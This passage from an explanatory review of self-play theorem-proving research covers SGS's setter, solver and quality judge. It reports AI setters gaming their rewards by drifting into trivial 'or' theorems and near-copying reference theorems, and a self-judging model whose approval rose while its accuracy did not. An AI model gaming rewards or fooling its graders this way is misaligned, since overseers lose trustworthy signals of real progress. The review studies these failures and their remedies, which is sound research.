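SGS probably limited the damage by having the solver keep practising on the original theorems and by using a proof checker to ensure that it never trained on a false proof. The solver wasted effort on useless theorems but learned nothing wrong from them, whereas in the unfiltered runs of *Survive or Collapse*, bad tasks destroyed the solver's ability.

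### The long run

The full system's fitted ceiling was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the original set, the best method without invented theorems. SGS passed the reinforcement learning ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. After 6.3 million attempts, its 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could with four attempts at each.

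Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 theorems unproved after four million attempts, and SGS eventually proved nearly 10% of them. The comparison is biased toward SGS because SGS had eight million attempts and because the researchers chose only theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to prove, so that method scores zero by definition.

These results also come from the training problems. A count of theorems solved at least once can never fall, so it would not show whether the solver was forgetting how to prove some of them. Bailey and colleagues checked for this separately and found that the share of theorems the solver could prove within eight fresh attempts rose steadily.

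Some of the proofs may be less meaningful than they seem. The theorems were translated into Lean automatically, and under the instructions for screening out unprovable ones, theorems with contradictory premises were to be kept, since anything follows from a contradiction. The runs also used Lean 4.15, which is old enough to have the bug that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe, though Bailey and colleagues report no sign of it. Both problems would also affect the other methods in the comparison, so they cast more doubt on the number of theorems proved than on the ranking of the methods.

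The other experiments changed the setter or the solver. A setter that never trained did better than no setter, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it produced, leaving less and less useful practice. This fixed setter did worse than one trained without a quality score, even though the trained one drifted into "or" statements. A setter trained without a quality score and without seeing the unsolved theorems brought no improvement. Tying practice to the unsolved theorems therefore seems to have mattered more than scoring its quality.

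The setter can also stop learning if the solver's attempts become too similar. Bailey and colleagues tried CISPO, a training method that, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. The solver's entropy fell quickly, and its eight attempts at a theorem usually all succeeded or all failed. In both cases the setter received no reward, a form of the disengagement seen in evolved programs and tests. The final result was essentially the same as with CISPO alone. The main runs avoided this by training the solver only on successful proofs of theorems it solved no more than half the time, which kept its attempts varied.

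### Whether the quality judge would hold

Bailey and colleagues wrote the judge's instructions themselves. They ran a long trial, read the theorems the setter produced, and told the judge to mark down the flaws they found. The final instructions list unrelated "or" clauses as a reason for a very low score, so it is not surprising that such theorems stayed rare. Adding that rule was much like adding a missing test to a test suite. The result shows that a judge can apply such a rule consistently, but not that it would recognise an exploit nobody had described.

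The setter trained against this judge for about 200 rounds without an obvious breakdown. Its average quality score started high and stayed high. A setter that had learned to fool the judge would also score highly, so the solver's continued proofs of new theorems are better evidence against a breakdown.

*CompassPlay* shows how a different quality signal failed on the same 3,323 theorems. As in its coding experiments, the setter earned more for tasks that would train the solver in the same direction as a reference. Here the reference was a theorem that the solver had already proved and the setter could see, so the easiest way to match it was to copy it. By round 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for reward were near-copies, many with only the names changed. With a reward for difficulty alone, near-copies had fallen below 1% by round 40. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed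 the copying, but again this fix was added only after people had noticed the problem.

SGS may have avoided this exploit because its setter works from unsolved theorems. If the setter copies one, the solver usually can't prove it, so the copy earns nothing. If that explanation is right, the protection came more from the proof checker than from the judge.

Evidence from models that judge answers is less encouraging. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on school mathematics using its own verdicts as the reward, while making it answer without much reasoning. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When three different models had to approve an answer, they still agreed on 55% of the wrong ones. Making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was given cut its approval of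 wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. This remedy is hard to apply to judging the quality of a theorem, because there is no answer for the judge to work out first.

Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen judge to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kind of practice that helps will change as the solver improves. But a judge that learns needs its own reward, and a poorly chosen one could bring back the failures of learned graders, such as approving everything. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) has a judge score questions and answers without known solutions, and rewards the judge for putting its scores in a readable format, which doesn't make them accurate. *J-Zero* (2026) instead trains its judge on comparisons whose labels don't depend on the judge's own judgments. For example, it assumes that an answer built up from easier subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt.

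Chen and Li propose using no judge. They link theorems in a network when the theorems would be about equally hard for any solver, and have the setter favour theorems that spread practice across the network. Their results are mathematical and depend on finding each theorem's neighbours efficiently.

Bailey and colleagues suggest training the judge to give high marks to practice problems that the solver proves shortly before it proves the original theorem. The proof checker would then supply the labels. They found that the solver did train on more of a theorem's practice problems as it came closer to proving the theorem. But a solver that was improving for other reasons would show the same pattern, so a judge trained this way might learn to reward problems for when they were solved rather than for how much they helped.
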